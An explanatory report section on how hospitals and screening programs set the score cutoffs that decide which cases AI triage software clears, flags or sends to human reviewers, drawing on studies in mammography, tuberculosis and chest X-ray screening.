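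Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, weigh cancers against false alarms using an estimate by Abbey and colleagues that catching one cancer is worth as much as avoiding 162 false alarms. If a net miss is also as bad as 500 reads, a false alarm is as bad as about three reads. Counting the avoided false alarms at that weight raises the best cutoff from 0.07 to 0.09.

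If reading time is given no value, the same ratio justifies ruling out very few cases. At 0.02, the system avoids 593 false alarms and adds two net misses, a small improvement. At 0.03, it avoids 1,345 and adds 11, which is worse than having radiologists read everything. Fan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the two earlier simulations, where no cutoff was significantly better than ordinary reading and the value of screening fell as the system ruled out more patients. They suggest that a small loss might be worth the time saved, but their measure doesn't include that time.

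Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and hard to justify, economically or ethically. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the figure of 500 reads. Their own limit requires no such value, but only because it stops at 0.05 however many reads the next step would save. In their table, going from 0.04 to 0.05 saves 630 reads for each additional net miss, and going from 0.05 to 0.07 saves about 690. A hospital that thought the first step worth making should also make the second, unless it cares about the total number of missed cancers in itself. Many hospitals would, because patients can understand a promise of "no more missed cancers than before".

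### How far the numbers carry

All four cutoffs come from a retrospective simulation at one site. Apart from the adjustment for *p*, the simulation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions about the remaining mammograms as they did originally. It also counts a cancer only if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months, so a mammogram counts as healthy if everyone missed the tumor until 14 months later.

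Mirai was built to predict cancer risk, not to find tumors. Chung and colleagues preferred a risk model because its scores are easy to convert into percentiles and match to the available staff. They note that the two kinds of model often perform similarly over one year, but a system trained to detect visible cancers could produce a quite different table. Mirai also used only two-dimensional images, while radiologists had three-dimensional ones for some of the women. A hospital that adopts the procedure should therefore set its own cutoffs.

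### Combining the methods

Before combining the methods, a hospital has to choose a limit on errors among patients with cancer. A limit on errors among all patients can hide missed cancers, as *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows for conformal prediction. In its lung cancer data, 22.8% of patients are positive. Label sets that include the true label for 90% of all patients could still omit it for 44% of the positives. Adjusting the scores for a lower prevalence reduced the number of reviews in these data, but partly by clearing patients who were positive.

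The hospital also needs a measured value to replace the 30%. Bernstein and colleagues propose a study in which radiologists read mammograms without the system and then with it at several cutoffs. The limit on missed cancers then determines the highest cutoff the hospital may use, and the hospital decides whether to use that cutoff or a lower one by weighing missed cancers against the reading saved. If the measured share were 30%, a hospital that valued a net miss at 500 reads would use the highest permitted cutoff, 0.05. One that valued it at 1,000 reads would use 0.04, which would remove 29% of the reading.

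The budget is applied last, to check whether the staff can read the remaining mammograms. At 0.05, radiologists still have 73,102 mammograms to read, 28% more than a department staffed for half the original number could handle. Such a department would have to hire to meet the limit unless its own study showed that radiologists find more than half of the retained cancers they used to miss.

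## How well people decide the cases sent to them

The mammogram calculations relied on an assumption about how many more cancers radiologists would find once the system had cleared part of their list. The cost formulas similarly require estimates of the share of positives that reviewers miss and the share of negatives that they wrongly flag. Rates measured when people decided every case may no longer apply, because a deferral band changes which cases reviewers see, how many they see and what they know about them.

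### Harder cases and a different share of positives

Cases that confuse a classifier often confuse people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied how well people can tell whether pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. Individual volunteers had labeled a broad sample of these pictures with 96% accuracy. When 198 other people saw only pictures that the classifier had deferred, with no information from the classifier, their accuracy was 58%.

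That drop overstates the difference in difficulty, because the researchers chose the deferred pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and the participants had only brief training. Still, participants who did not see the classifier's answer were right on 66% of the pictures it had classified correctly and only 51% of those it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. An organization that put the volunteers' 4% error rate into the cost formulas would greatly overestimate the value of a review.

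Cases that are hard for the classifier are less often hard for reviewers when the reviewers have information it lacks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the language model that scored the statements could not. Without the model's help, participants were right 68.9% of the time, and their accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower on statements for which the model's score was uninformative.

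Deferral also makes positives more common among the cases people review. In the example with 10,000 cases, 8% of all cases are positive, compared with 18% of the 2,700 that score between 0.05 and 0.90. This could help reviewers miss a smaller share of positives, because people tend to overlook what they are searching for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

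That is a 60% reduction in missed cancers, twice the 30% that Bernstein and colleagues assumed for radiologists reading after rule-out. But after rule-out, far fewer than half of the mammograms that radiologists read would be positive. The share with cancer would rise from 0.76% to 1.1% with Mirai's cutoff at 0.05, and to 2.2% with the cutoff at 0.20. The experiment makes it plausible that radiologists would find some of the cancers they used to miss, but it does not support any particular figure.

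The effect can also go the other way. In the example, if a platform automatically removes every post scoring above 0.90 and sends people the rest, positives fall from 8.4% to 5.7% of the posts reviewers see, and reviewers may start to miss more of them.

People also adjust their judgments if they know how the mix of cases has changed. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect for a policy in which the model accepts statements scored above 0.58 as true and people judge the rest without seeing the scores. They forecast that people would be right on 61.2% of those remaining statements if they judged exactly as before, and on 65.3% if they took into account that fewer of the statements were true. The researchers did not test this policy, but their forecasts for five others came within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

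A smaller workload might also help, since reviewers could spend longer on each case. Both experiments gave each participant a fixed number of cases, so they cannot show whether it does.

### Telling reviewers that the system deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested whether telling people that a classifier has deferred a case affects how well they decide it. They showed each participant 80 deferred pictures, each with the classifier's answer, a note that the classifier had deferred, both or neither. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people took the note as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort.

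The improvement raises overall accuracy more when the band is wide. Bondi and colleagues tried pairs of cutoffs on past data and chose a band that deferred about 1% of pictures. At that rate, 3.5 more correct answers per 100 deferred pictures add only 0.035 percentage points to overall accuracy. An organization that defers 27% of its cases, as in the example, would gain almost one percentage point.

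A similar message had a worse effect on clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's scores for all three conditions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The results for the conditions with misleading scores were:

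| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could see. The extra missed treatments persisted even though everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

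The message raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. Clinicians always assessed patients without AI before assessing others with it, so tiredness could explain part of the overall result.

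The two experiments differed in what people could see. The Serengeti task had one question per picture, so when a case was deferred, people saw only the picture. The clinicians saw scores for some conditions but not others. A mammography system with a single score is closer to the Serengeti task, while a chest X-ray system that scores a dozen conditions could have the same problem as the clinicians' tool.

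An increase in misses this large would change the cutoffs. Suppose, as before, that a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 1. The error rates in the table's top row justify a band from 0.07 to 0.14, while those in the bottom row justify a band only from 0.08 to 0.10. An organization that measured its reviewers' error rates before installing the system would make the band about three times too wide.

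### Showing reviewers the score

Many systems show the reviewer the classifier's answer along with the deferred case. In the Serengeti experiment, this lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Without the deferral note, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5 points on pictures the classifier got right and lowered it by nearly 9 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the classifier when it was right, so its answer could do more to mislead them than to help them.

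In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found something similar among professionals. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They then compared the readings with the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, which is when a deferral band sends a case to a person. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

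The researchers explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

log-odds of final estimate = 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The evidence from the AI is the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of the condition's overall frequency. Radiologists give this evidence a weight of 0.26, much less than full weight. Their more harmful mistake is treating the AI as an independent second opinion, although its probability comes from the same X-ray they read.

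Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist's estimate is 20% and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the overall frequency, the formula raises the radiologist's estimate to about 30%. But if the AI's figure comes from the same faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered, it adds no new information, and the estimate should stay at 20%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that such double counting can make people's decisions worse even when the AI's prediction is informative.

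Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

In the fact-checking experiment, showing the score on deferred cases did no harm, but hardly any good either. The researchers first had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, with the model's calibrated score on display. People were more accurate than the model only when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.50, they were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the model. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues then tested several arrangements on 2,000 other people:

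| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without scores | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 72.3% |
| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide between 0.33 and 0.69, with scores | 74.9% |
| People decide between 0.40 and 0.67, without scores | 74.7% |

When all errors are equally serious, a practical way to set the band is to put each edge at the score where people and the model are equally accurate. Here those scores are 0.33 and 0.69. This method uses people's measured accuracy at each score instead of one average error rate.

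The edges of the band depend on the people, so they stay in place when the model improves, but fewer cases fall between them. The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The share of statements sent to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the forecast gain over using the model alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The forecast assumes that people would be as accurate as before at any given score. If the statements that still confuse a stronger model are also harder for people, the gain would be smaller than 0.4 points.

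Participants did poorly outside the band mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model scored it as certainly true than when the score was 0.50. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise reports that people give weight to their own first assessments even though the AI is often more accurate.

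### Automation bias in mammography

People can also trust a system too much and follow its output even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. Of the 40 suggested ratings, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A definite rating may be harder to ignore than the probabilities in the chest X-ray study.

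A system presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026 tries to reduce automation bias by telling radiologists when to trust the AI. It sorts mammograms into reliably positive, reliably negative and uncertain zones, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment in the uncertain zone (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). The article reports the system's average sensitivity as 95% in its text and 93% in its summary, compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for radiologists without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

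These gains may not carry over to ordinary screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided radiologists cleared were positive. In a population where 0.76% of women have cancer, that share would be below 1% even if radiologists cleared everyone, so the test must have included an unusually high proportion of cancers. The published figures also combine the three zones, so they do not show how well radiologists did in the uncertain zone. Manisha Bahl, a radiologist who worked on the system, told Hall that it needs larger studies with radiologists and tests in more varied populations.

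### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, unlike a plain score band, sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the classifier to be right. Suppose all errors are equally serious, and the classifier is right on 60% of the cases scored 0.40 and 90% of those scored 0.10. If reviewers are right on 55% of the cases scored 0.40 and 97% of those scored 0.10, a band around 0.50 would send them the cases scored 0.40, which the classifier decides better, and not those scored 0.10, which the reviewers decide better.

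Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the method to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 trained two neural networks together. One classifies cases, and the other decides whether the classifier or a person should handle each one. Their loss for a training case is:

(1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × (reviewer's error + *γ*)

Here *s* is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 otherwise. The reviewer's error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and *γ* is a fixed cost of deferring, like *R* in the cost formulas. Minimizing the total trains the second network to recognize where the reviewer does better. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag extended the method to problems with more than two classes, using a single classifier that can also choose to defer and a training loss that leads to the best rule given enough data.

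Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialize in the cases it keeps. But Leitão and colleagues point out that it then learns little about the cases it defers, so its scores on those cases are useless as advice to reviewers, and it cannot take the cases over if reviewers are suddenly unavailable. They suggest training the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards.

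*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a method that learns at which of a finished classifier's scores clinicians were more reliable than the classifier. It learns this from the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis in each of a set of past cases, and does not need the images.

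Compared with British breast screening, which uses double reading and a further step to settle disagreements, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

These results come from decisions that clinicians made before CoDoC existed, when no system was deferring cases to them. In a later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments when they knew that the model had deferred, so a trial of CoDoC would have to measure clinicians' decisions again while they are using it. Germany's PRAIM study observed radiologists using AI in ordinary breast screening, but the AI was a different system.

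### Decisions and outcomes that nobody records

CoDoC could learn from British screening because radiologists had read every mammogram. Most organizations lack such complete records. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online fraud, where analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. Learning to defer needs an analyst's decision on every training case, and a version that models several analysts needs one from every analyst. If ten analysts all review the same purchases, they can review only a tenth as many as if they split the work.

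Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting what people would have decided in the cases they did not review. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails if the reviewed cases differ from the rest, as they do when a confidence band selects them.

Using a band makes the records of human decisions less complete over time. Once a system clears low-scoring mammograms by itself, the hospital no longer learns what radiologists would have decided about them. If radiologists get better at reading such mammograms, the new records will contain no evidence of it, and a rule trained on those records will have no basis for sending such cases to radiologists.

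The true outcome may be missing too. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a shop that declines a purchase can't find out whether it was fraudulent. Outcomes are easier to learn in cancer screening, because many missed cancers come to light later. But while a later diagnosis shows that the system missed the cancer, it doesn't show whether a radiologist would have caught it.

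An organization can fill some of these gaps by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases it would otherwise automate. It should mix these cases into the ordinary queue without marking them, since knowing why a case was sent can change how people judge it. The sample still slightly changes the proportion of positives that reviewers see. In the example, adding 700 of the cases scored 0.01 to the 2,700 deferred ones lowers it from 18% to 14%.

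Measuring the miss rate this way takes many reviews at low scores. Only one in 100 cases scored 0.01 is positive, so people would have to review 5,000 of them to see about 50 positives. If they missed ten of those 50, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 34%.

The miss rate has little effect on the lower cutoff. With the same costs as before and reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of negatives, the lower cutoff is 0.017 at a miss rate of 10% and 0.023 at 34%. Setting the upper cutoff requires a more precise estimate of the miss rate, but measuring it takes fewer cases at high scores, where positives are common. A random sample of 100 cases scored 0.95 would contain about 95 positives.

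## Who sets the cutoffs in radiology

Hospitals usually buy their classifiers, and the software often arrives with a cutoff already in it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening exams and recorded how the researchers in each one had chosen the cutoff:

| Source of the cutoff | Studies | Example |
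|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | 3 | A Swedish trial gives a second reader to exams with the vendor's top score |
| Preset on outside data | 4 | A Danish simulation clears scores below 5 and recalls women above 9.989, on a scale that ends at 10 |
| Tuned on internal validation data | 1 | A German simulation picks the pair of cutoffs that helps a single radiologist most |
| Aimed at a target | 2 | A Swedish simulation clears the lowest-scoring half of exams |
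| Fitted afterwards to the test data | 1 | A Turkish study maximizes Youden's index |
| No cutoff | 2 | Radiologists see the software's marks and decide everything themselves |

The groups overlap. An Australian study counts as one whose cutoff was preset on outside data, but its researchers also chose that cutoff to meet a target, having the software call about 4% of exams positive.

None of the 13 entries mentions the consequences of a missed cancer or a false alarm. The Turkish study comes closest, because Youden's index implies a relative weight for the two errors, though nobody chose that weight. The study also used the same exams to pick the cutoff and to measure accuracy. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, point out that this inflates sensitivity and specificity. Of the nine studies in their accuracy analysis,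 two had picked the cutoff this way, three had matched the specificity of a human reader, and four had used a default from the vendor or the model. The combined sensitivity was 73.3%, which they call an average of nine different questions.

Small differences in the cutoff can matter a lot. Another Danish study in the review simulated replacing the second radiologist with software. At a cutoff of 9.57, chosen to match human sensitivity, the program would have recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000. At 9.71, chosen to match human specificity, it would have recalled 2.71% and found 5.13. The lower cutoff therefore raises about 15 false alarms for each additional cancer found. The Dutch radiologists discussed earlier would probably accept that, since their own threshold implied a ratio between 18 and 35. Choosing whether to match sensitivity or specificity thus means deciding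 whether the additional cancers found justify the false alarms, even though both options sound technical.

In five of the 13 studies, the software decided how many people would read each exam. Detection hardly changed overall, and the five results agreed closely. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the agreement to each study having tuned its cutoff to preserve the existing sensitivity, but their table clearly supports this for only two of the five. When a cutoff is tuned this way, a finding that sensitivity held up partly reflects the tuning. The other three studies used a vendor's default, an outside preset and a workload target, so their results are better evidence of whether such cutoffs are safe.

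### A second reader for the top tenth

The Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara, a commercial system that scores each exam from 1 to 10. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues explain in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025) that the vendor calibrates the scale so that roughly a tenth of exams get each score. This fixes the size of each group rather than its cancer risk, so it is not calibration in the sense used so far. In the trial, two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. For exams that scored 8 or higher, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the image. They recalled the 1% of women with the highest risk unless they saw an obvious false positive.

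The saving follows almost directly from the scale. Of every 100 exams, 90 get one reading and 10 get two, for a total of 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. Ciurescu and colleagues reported an actual cut of 44.2%. The choice of cutoff therefore roughly sets the number of readings.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the main results for 105,915 women. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that appear between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 for ordinary double reading. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), with the upper limit just inside the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

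This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but weak evidence for putting the cutoff at 10, because the trial tested no other cutoff. The improvement also presumably came from the marks and scores that the radiologists saw, since the AI group found more cancers despite having far fewer second readings.

Linköping University Hospital uses the same software and gives a second reader to exams scoring 8, 9 or 10. That is about 130 readings per 100 exams, so the hospital saves 35% of readings instead of 45%. Lyth and colleagues modeled the costs for 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. At Linköping's cutoff, the hospital saves €20,703 in reading costs and pays €20,840 for the software. Reserving the second reader for a score of 10 would save about €5,900 more, or roughly €6 per woman over all her years of screening. The model assumes the detection rate from MASAI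 at both cutoffs, so it can't be used to estimate whether Linköping's cutoff finds more cancers.

The review's label, "vendor default", is therefore only partly accurate for this design. The vendor defined the ten scores, but someone else can decide which scores call for a second radiologist, and a hospital and a trial using the same product made different choices.

Other proposals go further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which software reads the exams first and sends only the high-risk ones to radiologists. This approach would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A double-reading program that keeps one reader for every exam can cut readings by at most half, so a 70% cut means that many mammograms would get no human reader.

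### Two cutoffs with a radiologist in between

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) describe a deferral band with a lower and an upper cutoff, which they call decision referral. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

The researchers set both cutoffs on validation data, exams set aside from training for this purpose. In these exams, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cutoff, and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one. The researchers preferred this pair because, of those they tried, it raised a single radiologist's sensitivity the most without lowering specificity. This is a version of the error-limit method, with the radiologist's own specificity as the limit.

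Sensitivity can rise even when the software clears 3% of cancers, because a single radiologist overlooks far more than 3% and the upper cutoff catches some of those. On exams from two other screening sites, radiologists working alone found 87.2% of the cancers. The combination found 2.6 percentage points more, raised specificity by one point and correctly cleared 63% of exams. The software alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the simulation couldn't count any that both of the original radiologists had missed.

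*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which observed a later version of the system at 12 German screening sites. The software had two cutoffs but made no decisions by itself. It tagged exams below the lower cutoff as normal, and radiologists still read them. For an exam above the upper cutoff, it showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the exam unsuspicious. The alert, called the safety net, marked the suspicious area.

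The cutoffs also had a new basis. Instead of aiming at a sensitivity and a specificity, the developers set them on past German exams so that the software would tag 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. For the AI group, at least one radiologist used the viewer that displayed the results. The software scored the control group's exams too, but both radiologists used an ordinary viewer:

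| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Tagged normal | 154,891 (59.4%) | 107,164 (53.3%) |
| Cancers found among those tagged normal | 20 | 25 |
| Above the safety-net cutoff | 3,959 (1.5%) | 3,140 (1.6%) |
| Alerts shown | 2,233 | – |
| Alerts that radiologists accepted | 1,077 | – |
| Cancers found after an accepted alert | 204 | – |

Radiologists accepted only 48% of the alerts, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept them all. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. Radiologists chose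 which exams to read with AI, sometimes after seeing the tag, so the comparison depends heavily on that adjustment.

Across both groups, the software tagged 262,055 exams (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. As a rough estimate, leaving these exams unread would save two readings each, or about 11,600 readings for every cancer missed. In the Mirai simulation, a cutoff of 0.05 saved about 1,400 readings for every cancer missed.

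The figure of 45 cancers may be too low. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams in the control group but 1.3 in the AI group. Those using the AI viewer could see the tag and spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged exam, compared with 30 seconds on an exam with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of them may have trusted the tag and overlooked a cancer. The counts are small, and the two groups' exams may have differed in other ways. But if the control group's rate applied to all the tagged exams, they would include about 61 cancers, and the number of readings saved per cancer would fall to about 8,600. Neither the 45 nor the 61 includes cancers that everyone missed.

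### A certificate to clear mammograms alone

In September 2026, Vara obtained EU certification for its software to report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist must still read every other exam. The certificate covers only organized screening, so it does not apply to women who come in with symptoms. In this report's terms, it permits rule-out with a single lower cutoff.

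The Next Web points out that radiologists read every exam in PRAIM, the main study behind the certification, so the study did not test leaving exams unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the tagged exams had gone unread, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Like the Mirai simulation, that calculation assumes that radiologists would decide the remaining exams exactly as they did before.

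Neither The Next Web nor Vara names a screening program that uses the new autonomous triage mode. Vara writes that programs "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and some national guidelines do not allow it. National authorities would decide whether software may clear mammograms alone. If a program adopted the mode, Vara's monitoring system would set the cutoff at each site, so the company would decide how many mammograms the software clears.

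### Software that only reorders the list

In the United States, "triage" software usually has a much smaller role. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration created a device class for software that alerts doctors to urgent images, such as a brain scan that may show a stroke. Under the regulation, the software may not remove any case from the reading list, and ordinary reading remains the default for every case, so coverage is zero wherever the manufacturer sets the cutoff.

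The cutoff still affects patients through waiting time. Suppose a radiologist has 100 X-rays to read at four minutes each, in no particular order. On average, a report is ready after 202 minutes. If the software moves ten X-rays to the front, their reports are ready after 22 minutes on average. An urgent X-ray that the software fails to flag waits behind those ten, and its report takes 222 minutes on average. With a lower cutoff that flags 50 X-rays, the averages rise to 102 minutes for flagged X-rays and 302 for the others. A manufacturer that lowers the cutoff to catch more urgent cases therefore makes all the flagged patients wait longer, and does the most harm to the urgent patients whom the software still misses.

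A miss here causes a delay of 20 or 100 minutes, but under Vara's certificate the delay could be two years, until the woman's next screening. An American hospital can therefore accept a manufacturer's fixed cutoff with much less worry than a screening program that uses rule-out can.

### Tuberculosis thresholds

In tuberculosis screening, the health service chooses the cutoff. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has conditionally recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and older, and WHO (2025) kept the recommendation. The software scores each X-ray, and people who score above the cutoff provide a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which confirms or rules out the disease. The laboratory therefore takes the place of the human reviewer, and its capacity limits how many people a program can refer.

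WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* leaves the choice of threshold to the user. WHO compared three products with human readers by setting each product to a sensitivity of 90% and looking at the resulting specificity. It used 90% to make the comparison consistent and did not recommend it as a setting. In *Determining the local calibration* (2021), a toolkit for national tuberculosis programs, WHO tells programs to choose a threshold based on local conditions, the aims of the screening and the costs they can accept. For example, a program that has few tests may have to accept more missed cases.

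One reason for not naming a universal number is that the scores have no common meaning. The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that publishes guidance for these programs, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not indicate the same risk as a 30 from another. Even two versions of one product can differ. Its training material gives preliminary results for versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB, with the share of laboratory tests that each cutoff saves:

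| Cutoff | Version 6: sensitivity | Version 6: tests saved | Version 7: sensitivity | Version 7: tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

As the Stop TB Partnership notes, version 7 is clearly better. When both versions save 55% of tests, version 7 finds 88% of cases, compared with 80% for version 6. But a program that installed version 7 and left its cutoff at 60 would find 88% of cases instead of 92% and save more tests, without anyone having chosen that tradeoff.

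*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and its research partners set a cutoff for a mobile screening project in a poor district of Manila. WHO's full calibration procedure requires a research study, which many programs cannot afford, so the team started with a cheaper rule. The project's radiologists had been referring 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran old X-rays through the software and found that it would refer the same share at a cutoff of 25.

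After two weeks, the project was referring 37.5% of the people it screened, and the team raised the cutoff to 28. Eight months later, it was referring 32.6%, and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive test. The team looked at the data, consulted staff and health officials, and raised the cutoff again, to 32. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share with a positive test fell to 4.2%. Per 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer referrals and seven fewer cases found. If the last change caused the whole drop, the team missed one case of an infectious and potentially fatal disease for about every 11 referrals it avoided. Some of the drop may have had another cause, because the truck moved between neighborhoods with different amounts of disease.

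The starting rule matches the software's referral rate to the radiologists' rate, but this does not ensure equal sensitivity, because software that refers 35% of people may not choose the same people as radiologists who refer 35%. The rule's advantage is that staff can check a referral rate within two weeks, while they cannot know sensitivity unless people below the cutoff are also tested.

### Default and local cutoffs for chest X-rays

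Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, compared a developer's default cutoffs with cutoffs chosen for one German university hospital. They estimated sensitivity from 563 X-rays that six radiologists had read, in which disease was unusually common. They then ran the software on 15,786 ordinary X-rays from the hospital to see how many it would flag at each cutoff. They lowered the cutoff until gaining one more percentage point of sensitivity would mean flagging more than one additional percentage point of X-rays. They did this separately for inpatients and outpatients.

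A radiologist then checked 200 X-rays from each group. Converted from percentages to counts, some of the results were:

| | Default: found | Default: false alarms | Local cutoff: found | Local cutoff: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, outpatients | 22 of 47 | 3 | 41 of 47 | 47 |
| Fluid around the lungs, inpatients | 71 of 93 | 12 | 87 of 93 | 36 |
| Nodules, outpatients | 13 of 16 | 41 | 15 of 16 | 124 |
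| Nodules, inpatients | 10 of 11 | 60 | 10 of 11 | 34 |

For fluid around the lungs, the default cutoff missed more than half of the outpatient cases. The local cutoff found 19 more but added 44 false alarms, which many hospitals would accept. For nodules in inpatients, the local cutoff was higher than the default and removed 26 false alarms without missing any more cases, although only 11 inpatients had nodules. For nodules in outpatients, the cutoff set by the same rule found two more cases but added 83 false alarms, and the software would have flagged about two-thirds of all outpatients.

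The rule went wrong there because it is a version of Youden's index, which Rudolph and colleagues present as the conventional alternative. If a share *p* of patients have the condition:

share flagged = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × share of healthy patients flagged

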